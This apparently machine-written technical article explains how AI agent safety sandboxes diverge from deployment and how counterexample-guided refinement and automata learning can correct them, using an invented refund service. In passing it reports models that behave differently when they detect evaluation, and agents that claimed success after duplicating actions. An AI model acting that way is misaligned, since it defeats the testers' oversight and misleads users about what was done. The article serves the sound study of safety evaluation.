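# Refining AI safety evaluation environments from deployment discrepancies

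## What is an evaluation environment, and how can deployment differ from it?

An evaluation environment, or sandbox, imitates the setting in which an AI system will work. Testers run the system there with tools, data, and simulated users and services to find out whether it behaves safely. In deployment, the system has real customers and uses services that other companies run and change. No sandbox reproduces all of these conditions, so a system can pass every test and later meet a condition that none of the tests included. A deployment discrepancy is a recorded difference between sandbox predictions and what happens in real use. Refining the sandbox means using these records to correct it.

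### Agents, sandboxes and traces

The systems being evaluated are agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by taking actions, usually calls to software tools (send this email, refund this payment), and choose each action based on the responses so far. A program around the model, called the harness, sends its calls to the tools and returns their responses. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that this is very different from ordinary software testing. When something fails, an agent may replan, retry, pick another tool or delegate the work, whereas a conventional program does not change its strategy partway through a test. An agent's tenth action depends on the nine responses before it, so one wrong response from the sandbox can change everything that follows.

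*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark whose sandbox simulates 35 commercial services, including Gmail, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It gives agents 809 tools for acting on these services, including one that creates a refund. Each service keeps its data in a database, every task starts from a fixed database state, and the same calls always produce the same results. In some tasks, a second language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. Reference solutions take a median of 17 tool calls. The ordered record of the agent's actions and the environment's responses is called a trace. Deployment can produce traces too, so the two settings can be compared step by step.

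*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) divides a sandbox into eight parts: the system under test, a model of the environment, a boundary, the inputs and disturbances that testers can vary, monitors, means of intervention, preserved records, and residual risk. For an agent that handles refunds, the environment would be a simulated payment service with its orders and customers. The boundary keeps the agent's requests from reaching a real bank. Testers choose the amounts and may inject faults, monitors log each call, and somebody can stop the run. The preserved records include the logs and software versions. Residual risk covers what the test left out, such as an untested delay, though testers can only record the gaps they have thought of.

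Singh and colleagues also sort sandboxes into five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins that mirror a physical asset, security ranges, legally supervised trials, and agent-based sandboxes built around tools and websites. In their account, the agent-based type tends to fail by leaving out the physical, legal, privacy and security consequences of an action. This matters because they treat a claim about deployment as only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs.

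### A refund service as a state machine

Here, an environment model is an explicit description of how the environment responds to actions. It is usually a state machine, which lists the states and gives the response and next state for each combination of state and input. Agent sandboxes seldom come with such a model. They are programs, and their rules for responding are spread through the code.

Writing such a model is feasible for at least part of a real service. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) models card authorization holds, which hotels use to reserve money on a guest's card at check-in and take it at check-out. Eight actions, such as authorize, capture, void and expire, change the hold. Differences between payment providers are constants in the model, so one description covers both Stripe and Adyen. The models have between 131 and 2,248 distinct states, and a computer examined all of them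 in 4.4 seconds.

In a much smaller, invented example, a refund service takes three inputs: a small refund, a large refund (over 500) and a balance request, which returns the number of refund payments made on the order. If the order is open, the service answers "ok" to a small refund and the order becomes settled, after which the service refuses all refunds. The service pays a large refund, but the confirmation does not arrive in time, so the service answers "timeout" and the order stays pending. The service does not treat a pending order as settled, so any second refund also goes through.

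| State of the order | Small refund | Large refund | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "ok", becomes settled | "timeout", becomes pending | 0 |
| Settled | "refused" | "refused" | 1 |
| Pending | "ok", becomes paid twice | "ok", becomes paid twice | 1 |
| Paid twice | "refused" | "refused" | 2 |

The builders of this service's sandbox assumed that the refund amount makes no difference. In the sandbox, an order is either open or settled. Any refund on an open order returns "ok" and settles it, and the sandbox rejects any further refund. The safety rule is that the service must never pay the same order twice.

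Suppose an agent must refund 800 on an open order. It sends the request and resends it if the response is "timeout". In the sandbox, the trace has one step, a large refund with the response "ok". The balance is 1 and the agent passes. In deployment, the same agent sends the large refund, receives "timeout", sends it again and receives "ok". The balance is 2, and the agent has broken the rule.

More testing in this sandbox would not have helped, because none of its states has two payments, so no agent can break the rule there. A more careful agent, one that checks the balance after a timeout, sees 1 and stops, would be safe in deployment. The sandbox gives both agents the same score because it never produces a timeout. The sandbox and deployment traces differ at the first response, "ok" against "timeout", before any harm has occurred. Somebody who compared deployment traces with the sandbox's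 predictions could therefore have caught the discrepancy even on an order where the agent happened not to retry.

### Why every sandbox simplifies

Evaluation environments are simplified partly for safety. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a candidate model acting on live external systems could leak data or do damage during the test, which is what the test is meant to prevent. The paper also notes that recreating the exact state of those systems can be infeasible.

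Yang and colleagues simulate services partly to keep scores comparable over time, because live services change between runs. Testing against the real services would also require creating accounts, permissions and linked records across many companies and restoring them before each run, and the companies' anti-abuse controls restrict automated account creation. The simulations cover only part of what the real services do. The simulated Google Docs, for example, supports 5 of the 40 request types in the real service's batch-update call.

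*MultiVerse* also leaves out, by default, the outages, quota errors and transport failures of live services. Its services came with an error simulator that could inject faults at random, but the team removed it from the evaluation code without testing it, because the experiment had low priority and the errors would have added noise to the scores. This seems a fair choice for a benchmark that ranks agents by skill, and Yang and colleagues disclose it. But testing whether an agent retries payments safely requires such faults. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety evaluation, has a similar limit. It lists environmental ambiguity and tool unreliability among the properties that its simulated environments cannot fully reproduce.

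An environment can also differ from deployment because its builders do not know how the real system behaves, and these differences are harder to plan for. Yang and colleagues built their services from public documentation and, apart from Google Calendar, did not compare them end to end with the real ones. Sharma had no access to the providers' own test systems and modelled only documented behaviour, while observing that differences between providers tend to surface only in production. For example, a merchant who has taken part of a hold releases the rest with a capture request at Stripe but a cancel request at Adyen. That difference could be worked out from the two sets of documentation, but a builder who relies on documentation cannot include behaviour that it does not mention.

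Companies simplify even the test versions of their own services. The payment company Paddle describes in its developer documentation, *Sandbox*, how its test environment differs from live accounts. The sandbox approves refunds automatically every ten minutes, while most live refunds need Paddle's approval. An agent tested only in the sandbox would therefore never encounter a refund that depends on someone's decision. The sandbox also tries to deliver a notification three times within about two minutes, while the live system tries up to 60 times over about two days. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, its sandboxes move no money through real banks or card networks, and the faults and disputes that developers can simulate vary by product.

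Simulated users are also simplifications. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares agents' errors with simulated and human users. Agents gave incorrect or incomplete output in 31.4% of tasks with simulated users, against 12.2% to 23.6% with different groups of humans. The rate of actions carried out with wrong details was 32.2% with simulated users and ranged from 23.2% to 45.8% across the human groups, with the highest rate among speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation therefore overstated how often agents gave incorrect or incomplete output, and understated how often they got the details of actions wrong for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

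Some discrepancies come from the model rather than the environment, since some models can tell evaluation from deployment and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### False alarms and omissions

An abstraction is a simplified model that treats many concrete states or inputs as one. The term comes from model checking, in which a computer searches the states of a system for violations of a rule. Real systems often have too many states to search, and *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) describes abstraction as among the most important remedies. The refund sandbox is an abstraction because it treats refunds of 20 and 800 as the same input.

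After the two inputs are merged, whether the model omits real behaviour or adds false behaviour depends on the responses the builder gives to the merged input. The builders of the refund sandbox copied the behaviour of small refunds, which removed the timeout. They could instead have let every refund either succeed or time out, as large ones do. The model would then include all of the real behaviour, but it would also let small refunds time out, which never happens in the real service.

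An over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes it as a reduction that preserves the original paths and introduces new ones. An under-approximation omits some things the real system can do. The same work gives the example of bounded model checking, which examines only runs up to a fixed length. A single model can also combine both kinds of approximation. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes models with "may" steps, which over-approximate the real ones, and "must" steps, which under-approximate them.

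The difference between the sandbox and the real environment determines what we can conclude from a test result. Let R be the set of traces that the agent and the real environment can produce together, M the set that the agent and the sandbox can produce, and B the set of traces that break the safety rule.

- If R ⊆ M (over-approximation) and no trace in M belongs to B, then no trace in R does either. A clean result carries over to deployment, provided that the check covered all of M and not just a sample. A failure may not carry over, because the failing trace may lie outside R.
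- If M ⊆ R (under-approximation in the strict sense, with nothing added), a failure in the sandbox is a failure that can happen in reality. A clean result proves little, since the bad traces may be among those that M lacks.

A false alarm is a trace that belongs to M and B but not to R, meaning a failure that can happen in the sandbox but not in reality. In model checking, this is called a spurious counterexample. In the alternative refund sandbox, an agent that handles only small refunds and retries after timeouts would appear to pay an order twice, which cannot happen in the real service. An omission is a trace that belongs to R but not to M. It is dangerous when it also belongs to B, as the double payment of 800 does.

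The two-state refund sandbox strictly fits neither definition, because it lacks the timeout and also returns "ok" for large refunds, which the real service never does. Handwritten sandboxes are probably often mixed in this way, and then neither guarantee holds for the whole sandbox. It is safer to use the two terms to describe the direction of error at a particular point than to label an entire sandbox.

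False alarms occur in practice. *OccuBench* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate the environment, documents three tasks that agents failed because of the simulator. In one, the agent had to assign a database specialist to an incident. The simulator left the specialist in the task's specification off the staff list, so the agent assigned the only candidate it was shown. In the other two, the simulator invented hospital rooms or enforced rules that nobody had specified. The agent's strategy was correct each time. These were task failures rather than safety violations, but they have the same structure as a false safety alarm. The missing specialist counts as a false alarm rather than an omission because the specified environment could never return the shortened list.

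Omissions matter most for agent safety. People can investigate a false alarm when it appears during testing, but a dangerous omission leaves no sign, so testers see only a clean report. Generating more scenarios does not necessarily help. Singh and colleagues give the example of a driving simulation that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking.

### How much a missing timeout can hide

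Timeouts are ambiguous in real services too, not only in the invented refund service. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's request for a $200 hotel payment that gets no reply in time. The payment may still be queued at the provider and complete minutes later, or it may already have completed with only the reply lost. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) adds a third case, in which the request failed before it ran. If the agent then looks up the operation and finds nothing, all three remain possible, because lookup results can be out of date. A retry completes the task if the request never ran, but duplicates it in the other two cases unless the service can recognise the repeat. Services therefore offer idempotency keys, which are labels that a client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once.

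Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured what agents do in such cases. Li built a sandbox called LIMBO with six simulated services and twelve kinds of injected fault, three of which, by Li's account, earlier agent benchmarks had omitted. One is the late commit, in which a request takes effect after it has timed out. When an action had already taken effect and only the reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first and found the completed action. With late commits, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because they checked before it had taken effect, found nothing, and tried again. Across the whole study, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

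These rates apply only once the fault has occurred, so they do not show how often agents duplicate actions in real use. They also do not concern refunds, which LIMBO treats as harmless to repeat. The duplicates were mostly of actions that take no idempotency key, such as emails, tickets and software deployments. The comparison does show that these models would have looked nearly flawless in a sandbox with lost replies but no late commits. The invented refund service is easier than LIMBO in one respect, because its balance is correct immediately and an agent can avoid a duplicate by checking it.

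### Two different repairs

To repair a false alarm, the testers start from a failing trace they already have. They can check it against the detailed system, find that it cannot happen there, and refine the model at that point until the trace disappears. This repair removes behaviour from the model. In the alternative refund sandbox, it means distinguishing small refunds from large ones.

To fix an omission, the builders must add the missing behaviour, which they can learn about only from outside the sandbox, by watching the real service or sending it requests. They may also need to add more than they expect. Suppose they learn of the timeout and change the response to large refunds from "ok" to "timeout", but still mark the order as settled. The sandbox then rejects the agent's retry, the balance stays at 1, and the careless agent passes again. The builders also need to add the pending state,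 but settled and pending orders both show a balance of 1, so they can distinguish the two only by trying a second refund.

An engineer who has the full deployment trace can make this correction without any theory. But *MultiVerse* has 809 tools, real services keep changing, and a fix for one trace doesn't show how many similar gaps remain. Computer science has two older methods for correcting a wrong model step by step. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) adds detail to a model wherever it has raised a false alarm. Active automata learning builds a state machine of an unknown system by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Can a similar procedure correct the sandboxes in which people test AI agents, or must engineers keep repairing them case by case?

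## How does refinement from false alarms work, and when does it end?

CEGAR comes from the model checking of chip designs. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of a design's description, so engineers used to simplify designs by hand, which took considerable creativity. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this work in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). A longer version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), gives the full proofs.

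The method uses a detailed description of a system, called the concrete system, and an abstract model of the same system. It takes the concrete system as the truth. For an agent's sandbox, the concrete system would be the sandbox program itself.

### Building the abstract model

The concrete system has a set of states S, a set of initial states I ⊆ S, and a set of steps T, where T(s, t) means that the system can go from s to t in one step. An abstraction function h assigns every concrete state to an abstract state. If h(s) = h(t), the model treats s and t as one. The rest of the abstract model follows from h:

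- An abstract state a is initial if h(s) = a for some initial concrete state s.
- The abstract model has a step from a to b if there are concrete states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and T(s, t).

This construction is called existential abstraction because an abstract step exists whenever at least one corresponding concrete step exists. The abstract model over-approximates the concrete one. Every concrete path has an abstract counterpart, but an abstract path can also combine steps that no single concrete path contains.

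The function h must also merge only states that agree on the basic facts mentioned in the rule under test. For a rule against double payment, for example, h must not merge a state with one payment and a state with two. Clarke and colleagues prove that, under this condition, if a rule about all paths holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the concrete system.

The converse fails, as the paper's traffic light example shows. The light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the rule says that it must always turn red again eventually. Suppose h merges green and yellow into "go". The concrete step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever and break the rule, although the real light obeys it.

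### The loop step by step

1. Build an abstract model. The tool chooses the first h by reading the program. It merges states that agree on every condition in the rule and in the program's branches.
2. Check the rule on the abstract model. If it holds, it also holds in the concrete system, and the procedure stops.
3. If the rule fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which in the simplest case is a finite path a₁, …, aₙ of abstract states. Replay it on the concrete system. Let X₁ be the set of initial concrete states that h maps to a₁. Let Xᵢ be the set of concrete states that h maps to aᵢ and that the system can reach in one step from Xᵢ₋₁. If none of these sets is empty, the failure is real, and the procedure reports it and stops.
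4. If some set is empty, the counterexample is spurious. Find the first empty set, Xᵢ. The path from a₁ to aᵢ is the shortest prefix that the concrete system cannot replay, and the replay got stuck in aᵢ₋₁. Split aᵢ₋₁ so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

(The introductions of both papers describe the state to split as the last one in the prefix, but their definitions and algorithms split the one before it, as here.)

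The refinement splits the concrete states that h merged into aᵢ₋₁. Dead ends are states that the replay reached but that have no step to aᵢ. Bad states have a step to aᵢ, but the replay cannot reach them. The false alarm arose because the abstract model merged these two kinds, so the refinement must separate them. Any remaining states are irrelevant and can go on either side. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, twelve concrete states form four groups of three. The replay reaches only state 9 in the third group, and 9 has no step into the fourth. State 7 has such a step, but the replay never reaches it. The split must therefore separate 7 from 9, while 8 can join either.

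A counterexample can also end in a loop, like the light that stays on "go". Clarke and colleagues prove that replaying the loop for a limited number of rounds is enough to tell whether the alarm is false. The limit is one more than the number of concrete states in the smallest abstract state on the loop. "Go" contains two concrete states, so three rounds are enough. The light can be green in the first round and yellow in the second, but it must be red in the third, so the alarm is false.

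### The refund rule, proved for the sandbox

Suppose the invented refund sandbox's program keeps two variables, the order's status (open or settled) and the number of payments (0, 1 or 2, capped at 2). These have six possible combinations, but an order starts as (open, 0) and can only become (settled, 1), so the other four never occur. The rule is that the number of payments never reaches 2, whatever requests an agent sends.

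The first abstract model ignores the status, so h merges open and settled orders with the same number of payments. Its three abstract states are no payments, one payment and two payments. It has a step from none to one because (open, 0) leads to (settled, 1), and a step from one to two because the program would pay a refund in the state (open, 1) if an order ever got there. The model checker therefore reports two small refunds in a row and a double payment.

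The replay starts with X₁ = {(open, 0)}. After the first refund, X₂ = {(settled, 1)}. The sandbox rejects the second refund, so X₃ is empty and the alarm is false. The replay fails in the abstract state "one payment", which contains the dead end (settled, 1), the bad state (open, 1), and no irrelevant states. Splitting "one payment" to separate these two gives a model with four abstract states. The first refund now leads to "one payment, settled", and no step leads from there to two payments. The rule holds in this model, so the procedure stops after one refinement, having proved that the sandbox never pays an order twice.

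The real service still can, after a large refund. The proof is correct, but it is about the sandbox, which has no pending orders.

### When the loop ends

For a finite system, the loop always ends, because each refinement splits at least one abstract state and every abstract state must contain at least one concrete state. If the system has |S| concrete states and the first model has k abstract states, there can be at most |S| − k refinements. In the refund example, the limit was three, and one was enough. In the worst case, the abstract model becomes as detailed as the concrete system, so the abstraction saves nothing.

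Clarke and colleagues also prove that the method is complete, meaning it ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Their theorem covers rules that must hold on all paths and whose violations are paths or loops. A rule such as "never pay twice" qualifies, because a finite path is enough to show a violation.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a small model. There are usually several ways to separate the dead ends from the bad states, and the best is the coarsest, which creates the fewest new abstract states. In one of the paper's examples, one correct split of a failing state produces six pieces and another produces four. Finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm works in all cases unless P = NP. The tool can't just cut the state in two, because it stores the abstraction as groupings of variable values, and a split must follow those groupings. Under this constraint,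 irrelevant states make the problem hard because each could go on either side. Without them, there is a unique coarsest refinement, which the tool can find in polynomial time.

Even a good approximation is probably too hard to compute in general. Clarke and colleagues sketch an argument for this from the difficulty of colouring graphs with few colours, but don't give a rigorous proof. Their tool puts all irrelevant states on the same side as the bad ones and solves the easier problem. This always removes the false alarm, though it may split more than necessary. Extra splits make the model larger and require more computation, but the answer is still correct.

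In practice, the speedup varied. The 2003 paper compares the tool with a standard model checker that already ignored variables with no influence on the rule. On one industrial design, the time fell from 617 seconds to 15. On a public benchmark called "guidance", it fell only from 35 seconds to 30. The largest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. The tool needed three refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

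Refinement may never end for programs with unbounded data. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002), in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, point out that checking software is undecidable, even for a rule as simple as "this assertion never fails". Therefore, no refinement procedure can end with a correct answer for every program. Software checking tools usually describe abstract states with predicates, statements such as "x ≤ y" that are true or false in each concrete state. Each refinement adds predicates, and for an infinite-state program there may always be another to add.

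Refinement can continue forever without reaching a proof, as an invented example shows. A ledger has two counters with no upper limit. Each refund adds one to both, and each cancellation subtracts one from both. The rule is that when the first counter is zero, so is the second. A model that records only whether each counter is zero raises a false alarm after one refund and one cancellation, because it allows the first counter to return to zero while the second does not. A tool can remove this alarm by also recording whether each counter equals 1. The next false alarm involves two refunds and two cancellations, so the tool adds "equals 2", and so on. Each refinement is correct and removes its false alarm, but the sequence never ends. The single predicate "the counters are equal" would have proved the rule immediately.

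So for infinite systems, whether refinement ends can depend on how a tool chooses its predicates. Jhala and McMillan report in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* that the usual heuristics often diverge in this way on simple examples. Their method is guaranteed to find sufficient predicates, provided some exist in the logical language the tool uses.

Ball and colleagues called refinement "largely a black-art" and offered a different kind of guarantee for it. They compared it with an older technique called widening, which makes an analysis finish sooner by dropping conditions. For example, an analysis that has found "x ≥ 0 and x ≤ n" for a loop might keep only "x ≥ 0". Whether widening succeeds depends on which conditions it drops and when, so they imagined an oracle that always guesses the best choice. They proved that a particular form of refinement, which works backwards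 from the unsafe states and has no oracle, succeeds whenever backward analysis with this oracle does. On some programs both methods still run forever, and someone watching a long run cannot tell in general whether it is about to finish.

### Rules that allow a small probability of failure

Language models and simulated users usually choose their outputs partly at random, so an operator might want a rule about a rate, for example that at most 3% of runs end in a double payment. A single failing path refutes this rule only if its own probability exceeds 3%. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that a probabilistic counterexample is a set of finite paths whose combined probability is high enough to break the rule. Ordinary model checking does not produce such a set, so finding one takes a separate algorithm. Han, Katoen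 and Damman (2009) showed in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* that finding the most probable violating path amounts to finding the shortest route through a graph. Methods for listing the next-shortest routes then give the smallest set of paths that breaks the rule.

Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang built the refinement loop in *Probabilistic CEGAR* on this idea. When the abstract model's probability of failure exceeds the permitted limit, their tool lists the failing abstract paths from most to least probable, replays each one on the concrete program, and collects those the program can follow. If the total probability of the collected paths exceeds the limit, the tool must still check that they can all start from the same concrete state.

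Suppose two failing paths each have a probability of 2%, and the limit is 3%. In the abstract model, their probabilities add up to 4%, which triggers an alarm. Both paths are possible in the concrete system, but one occurs only for orders in dollars and the other only for orders in euros, a distinction missing from the abstract model. No order therefore has more than a 2% chance of a double payment along these paths. If there are no other failing paths, the alarm is false even though both paths are real. This cannot happen in ordinary CEGAR, because a single path that replays successfully is a real failure.

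The check can also be inconclusive. Let p be the limit, m the highest total probability that the collected paths have from any single concrete starting state, and ε the total probability of the failing abstract paths not yet collected. The counterexample is real if m > p, spurious if m + ε ≤ p, and undecided otherwise. For example, if m = 2%, p = 3% and ε = 1.5%, the remaining paths might push the total over the limit. Collecting more paths makes ε as small as the user likes, but requires more replays.

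The refinement is weaker too. If a single path is spurious, the tool can remove it with the methods used for ordinary programs. If the paths are all real but start from different states, the tool splits the initial states with a heuristic that may not remove the counterexample. The method also gives only upper bounds on the probability of failure, though these equalled the exact values in the finite case studies. On the largest model of a wireless network protocol, the tool finished in 311 seconds, while PRISM, the leading conventional checker, did not finish within its two-hour limit. On a file-transfer protocol where most details mattered, PRISM took 26 seconds and the tool took 91.

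A set of paths is enough as a counterexample to a limit on the probability of one bad event. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, show that sets of paths are not enough for some more complex safety rules. For these rules, their counterexample is a small Markov decision process, a model in which some steps depend on a choice and others on chance. Finding the smallest such counterexample is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

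These methods all assume that the concrete system's probabilities are correct. If a sandbox's simulated users make different mistakes from real users, and at different rates, the sandbox can satisfy a rule about rates and still provide little evidence about deployment.

### False alarms caused by the agent

So far, the rule has had to hold for every possible sequence of requests. A proof of this covers any agent, but many useful services would fail the requirement because a careless enough agent can do damage almost anywhere. The alternative is to check the environment together with one particular agent. This introduces a new kind of false alarm, in which the environment permits a harmful step that the agent would not take.

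The careful agent from the refund example retries after a timeout only if the balance is 0. Suppose the abstract model merges the situations "timeout, balance 0" and "timeout, balance 1". The agent would retry in the first, so the model allows a retry in the merged state, which raises a double-payment alarm. The service would pay a second time if it received the retry. The alarm is false only because this agent sees a balance of 1 and doesn't send it.

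Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), handle such alarms for agents whose policy, the function that picks one action in each state, is a small neural network. Their tool first checks whether the environment can follow the abstract path. If it can, the tool runs the network on each state of one concrete version of that path. Where the network picks a different action from the one on the path, the tool refines the model in one of two ways. It either isolates that state from all others or finds a second state in the same abstract state where the network does pick the harmful action, and separates the two. Separating the balances 0 and 1 would be a refinement of the second kind, which coped better with the harder problems.

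The tool replays only one concrete path per round, so it may refine the model even when another version of the path would have been a real failure. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the tool still finishes with a correct answer on finite state spaces, because every refinement separates concrete states that the model had merged.

The experiments used 27 combinations of a network and a planning task, such as stacking blocks or solving sliding puzzles. With a limit of twelve hours for each combination, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found real failures in 6 and reached no answer for 7. General-purpose verification methods found failures in the same 6 but proved none of the policies safe. In a transport task, almost all refinements concerned the network's decisions, while in the other tasks most concerned the environment.

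These networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each, and the tool seldom got beyond about 80 predicates. A language model has billions of parameters, its "state" includes the whole conversation so far, and it may give different answers to the same input, so this kind of check looks far off for language models. A proof would also apply only to a specific network and set of starting states, so any update to the agent would require a new proof. For language-model agents, it seems more realistic to check the environment against every action the agent's tools permit and accept more false alarms.

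### What the proof assumes about the real service

The theorems above connect the abstract model to the concrete system. If the concrete system is a sandbox, a proof applies to the real service only if the sandbox over-approximates that service. Clarke and colleagues express this requirement as a relation called simulation. Each initial state of the real service must have a matching initial state in the sandbox, and matching states must agree on the facts in the rule. Whenever the real service can take a step from a state, the sandbox must be able to take a step from the matching state so that the two end in matching states again.

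The refund sandbox fails this test at the second step. Its only reachable state with one payment is "settled", which has no step to match the real service's second payment.

What CEGAR does with this gap is worth following in detail. Suppose somebody had a complete description of the real service and built the first abstract model from that instead, again recording only the number of payments. The result would be exactly the same three-state model, with the same alarm. Only the replays differ:

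| Abstract state | Replay in the sandbox | Replay in the real service |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | Open | Open |
| One payment | Settled | Settled or pending |
| Two payments | None, so the alarm is spurious | Paid twice, so the alarm is real |

The crude model of the sandbox thus contained a warning that was true of deployment. CEGAR replayed the warning in the sandbox, classified it as false and refined the model until the warning was gone. Let A be the set of traces that the abstract model allows, alongside the earlier sets R (real traces), M (sandbox traces) and B (traces that break the rule), all described at the same level of detail. Existential abstraction guarantees M ⊆ A. The loop treats every trace in both A and B but outside M as an error in the model, without checking whether the trace belongs to R. A coarse model may happen to cover some real behaviour that the sandbox lacks,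 and refinement can remove that coverage.

The loop also cannot add behavior that the sandbox lacks, so running it longer only brings the abstract model closer to the sandbox. Every abstract step exists because of some step in the sandbox, and splitting states only removes combinations of steps. The same holds if the refinement splits categories of inputs, such as small and large refunds, instead of states. Since the sandbox never returns "timeout", no model built from it will contain that response, and no spurious counterexample can reveal that it is missing.

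Chip verification depends on the same assumption. Fujitsu engineers had reduced their design by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600 before Clarke and colleagues applied their tool, so the tool's guarantee applies only to the reduced version. But chip designers have the full design and can compare the two, while the builders of an agent's sandbox usually have no full description of the outside services.

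This difficulty remains in a more permissive sandbox, like the alternative one in which any refund can time out. If the builders replayed its false alarms about small refunds there, the alarms would only be confirmed, because the sandbox allows those timeouts. To find out which alarms are false, the builders would have to try the requests on the real service.

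## How can a model of the environment be learned by querying it?

Active automata learning queries the real system directly and treats its responses as the truth, so it can add behaviour that the sandbox lacks, which CEGAR cannot do. *A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026) lists network protocols, bank cards and biometric passports among the systems that researchers have modelled this way. One team learned how several operating systems implement TCP, a basic internet protocol, and found that every implementation deviated from the published standard in ways that a sandbox built from documentation would have missed.

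### Two kinds of query

Most methods descend from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm, called the learner, queries a teacher that can answer two kinds of question about the system.

- In a membership query, also called an output query, the learner chooses an input sequence and receives the system's outputs, starting from the initial state.
- In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model, called the hypothesis. The teacher either confirms that it matches the system on every input sequence or returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two give different outputs.

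Learning from membership queries alone can be very slow. Suppose a lock opens only for one code of n binary digits. An argument in Angluin (1988), *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows that a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 attempts, because each failed attempt rules out only one of the 2ⁿ codes. With 20 digits, that is more than a million attempts, even though a state machine with a little over 20 states describes the lock. A single trace of someone opening the lock reveals the code. Fortz and colleagues note that equivalence queries alone are not enough for efficient learning either. L* therefore combines the two.

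L* assumes that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input sequence always produces the same outputs. It also assumes that the system can return to its initial state after each query. For the refund service, this means starting each sequence with a new order.

### The observation table

L* keeps the outputs in a table. Each row stands for an input sequence sent first, each column for a sequence sent after it, and each cell contains the outputs to the column's sequence. If two rows have the same contents, the learner provisionally assumes that their sequences lead to the same state. The upper part of the table holds the sequences the learner uses to reach states, and the lower part holds each of these sequences extended by one input.

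Angluin's original algorithm learned machines that only accept or reject a sequence. The version for machines with outputs begins with the empty sequence in the upper part and one column for each input. It then works as follows:

1. Fill the empty cells with membership queries.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every lower row matches some upper row. A lower row without a match is a new state, so move it to the upper part, add its extensions and return to step 1.
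3. Check that the table is consistent. If two upper rows match, they must still match after the same input extends both. If they don't, they stand for different states, so add a column that separates them and return to step 1.
4. Build the hypothesis. Each distinct upper row becomes a state. To find where an input leads from that state, extend the row's sequence by the input and look up the matching upper row.
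5. Ask an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, add it and all its prefixes to the upper part and return to step 1.

Consistency is the less obvious of the two checks. Suppose the refund service's table had only a balance column. The rows "small refund" and "large refund" would both contain 1 and look like one state. But another small refund would leave the balance at 1 after "small refund" and raise it to 2 after "large refund". The learner would therefore add the column "small refund, then balance", which separates settled orders from pending ones.

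### The refund service, learned after one discrepancy

The hypothesis here is the two-state sandbox. In deployment, the real service receives three requests for one order: a large refund, then a small refund, then the balance. The sandbox predicts the responses "ok, refused, 1", but the service returns "timeout, ok, 2".

This trace shows that the sandbox is wrong but gives little information about the right model. No input occurs twice in it, so even a single-state machine could have produced it by always returning "timeout" for large refunds, "ok" for small ones and 2 for balance requests. The membership queries that follow reveal the other states.

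The sandbox had two upper rows, the empty sequence and "small refund". The learner adds the trace and its prefixes, discards the sandbox's responses, and fills the cells by querying the real service:

| Inputs already sent | Small refund | Large refund | Balance | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "ok" | "timeout" | 0 | Open |
| Small | "refused" | "refused" | 1 | Settled |
| Large | "ok" | "ok" | 1 | Pending |
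| Large, small | "refused" | "refused" | 2 | Paid twice |
| Large, small, balance | "refused" | "refused" | 2 | Paid twice |

Extending any of these sequences by one input gives a row already in the table, so the table is closed. The last two rows match and still match after any further input, so the table is also consistent. The four distinct rows correspond to the four states of the real service.

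The deployment trace supplied only three of the cells: the "timeout" in the first row, the "ok" for a small refund in the third, and the 2 in the fourth. The rest of the third row matters just as much. Builders who repair only the response to a large refund, and still mark the order as settled, in effect assume that the "large" row equals the "small" row. This mistake cannot occur with L*, because it fills in the "large" row before determining which state the sequence leads to.

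A learner that started with an empty table would have found the same four states without the trace, by closing the table. The trace was useful because it showed that the sandbox needed correcting. The learner needs a counterexample when a difference appears only after a long sequence of requests. For example, if the service locked an order after the hundredth balance request, the table would be closed and consistent with four states, but its sequences would be too short to trigger the lock.

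This depends on the learner having separate inputs for small and large refunds. With a single input called "refund", the same sequence would produce "ok" on one order and "timeout" on another, which L* cannot handle. Some tools also correct the inputs. Fortz and colleagues describe one, Tomte, which uses CEGAR to refine the mapping between the learner's abstract inputs and the real actions. In the refund example, this would split "refund" by amount.

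### Why one counterexample corrects both directions of error

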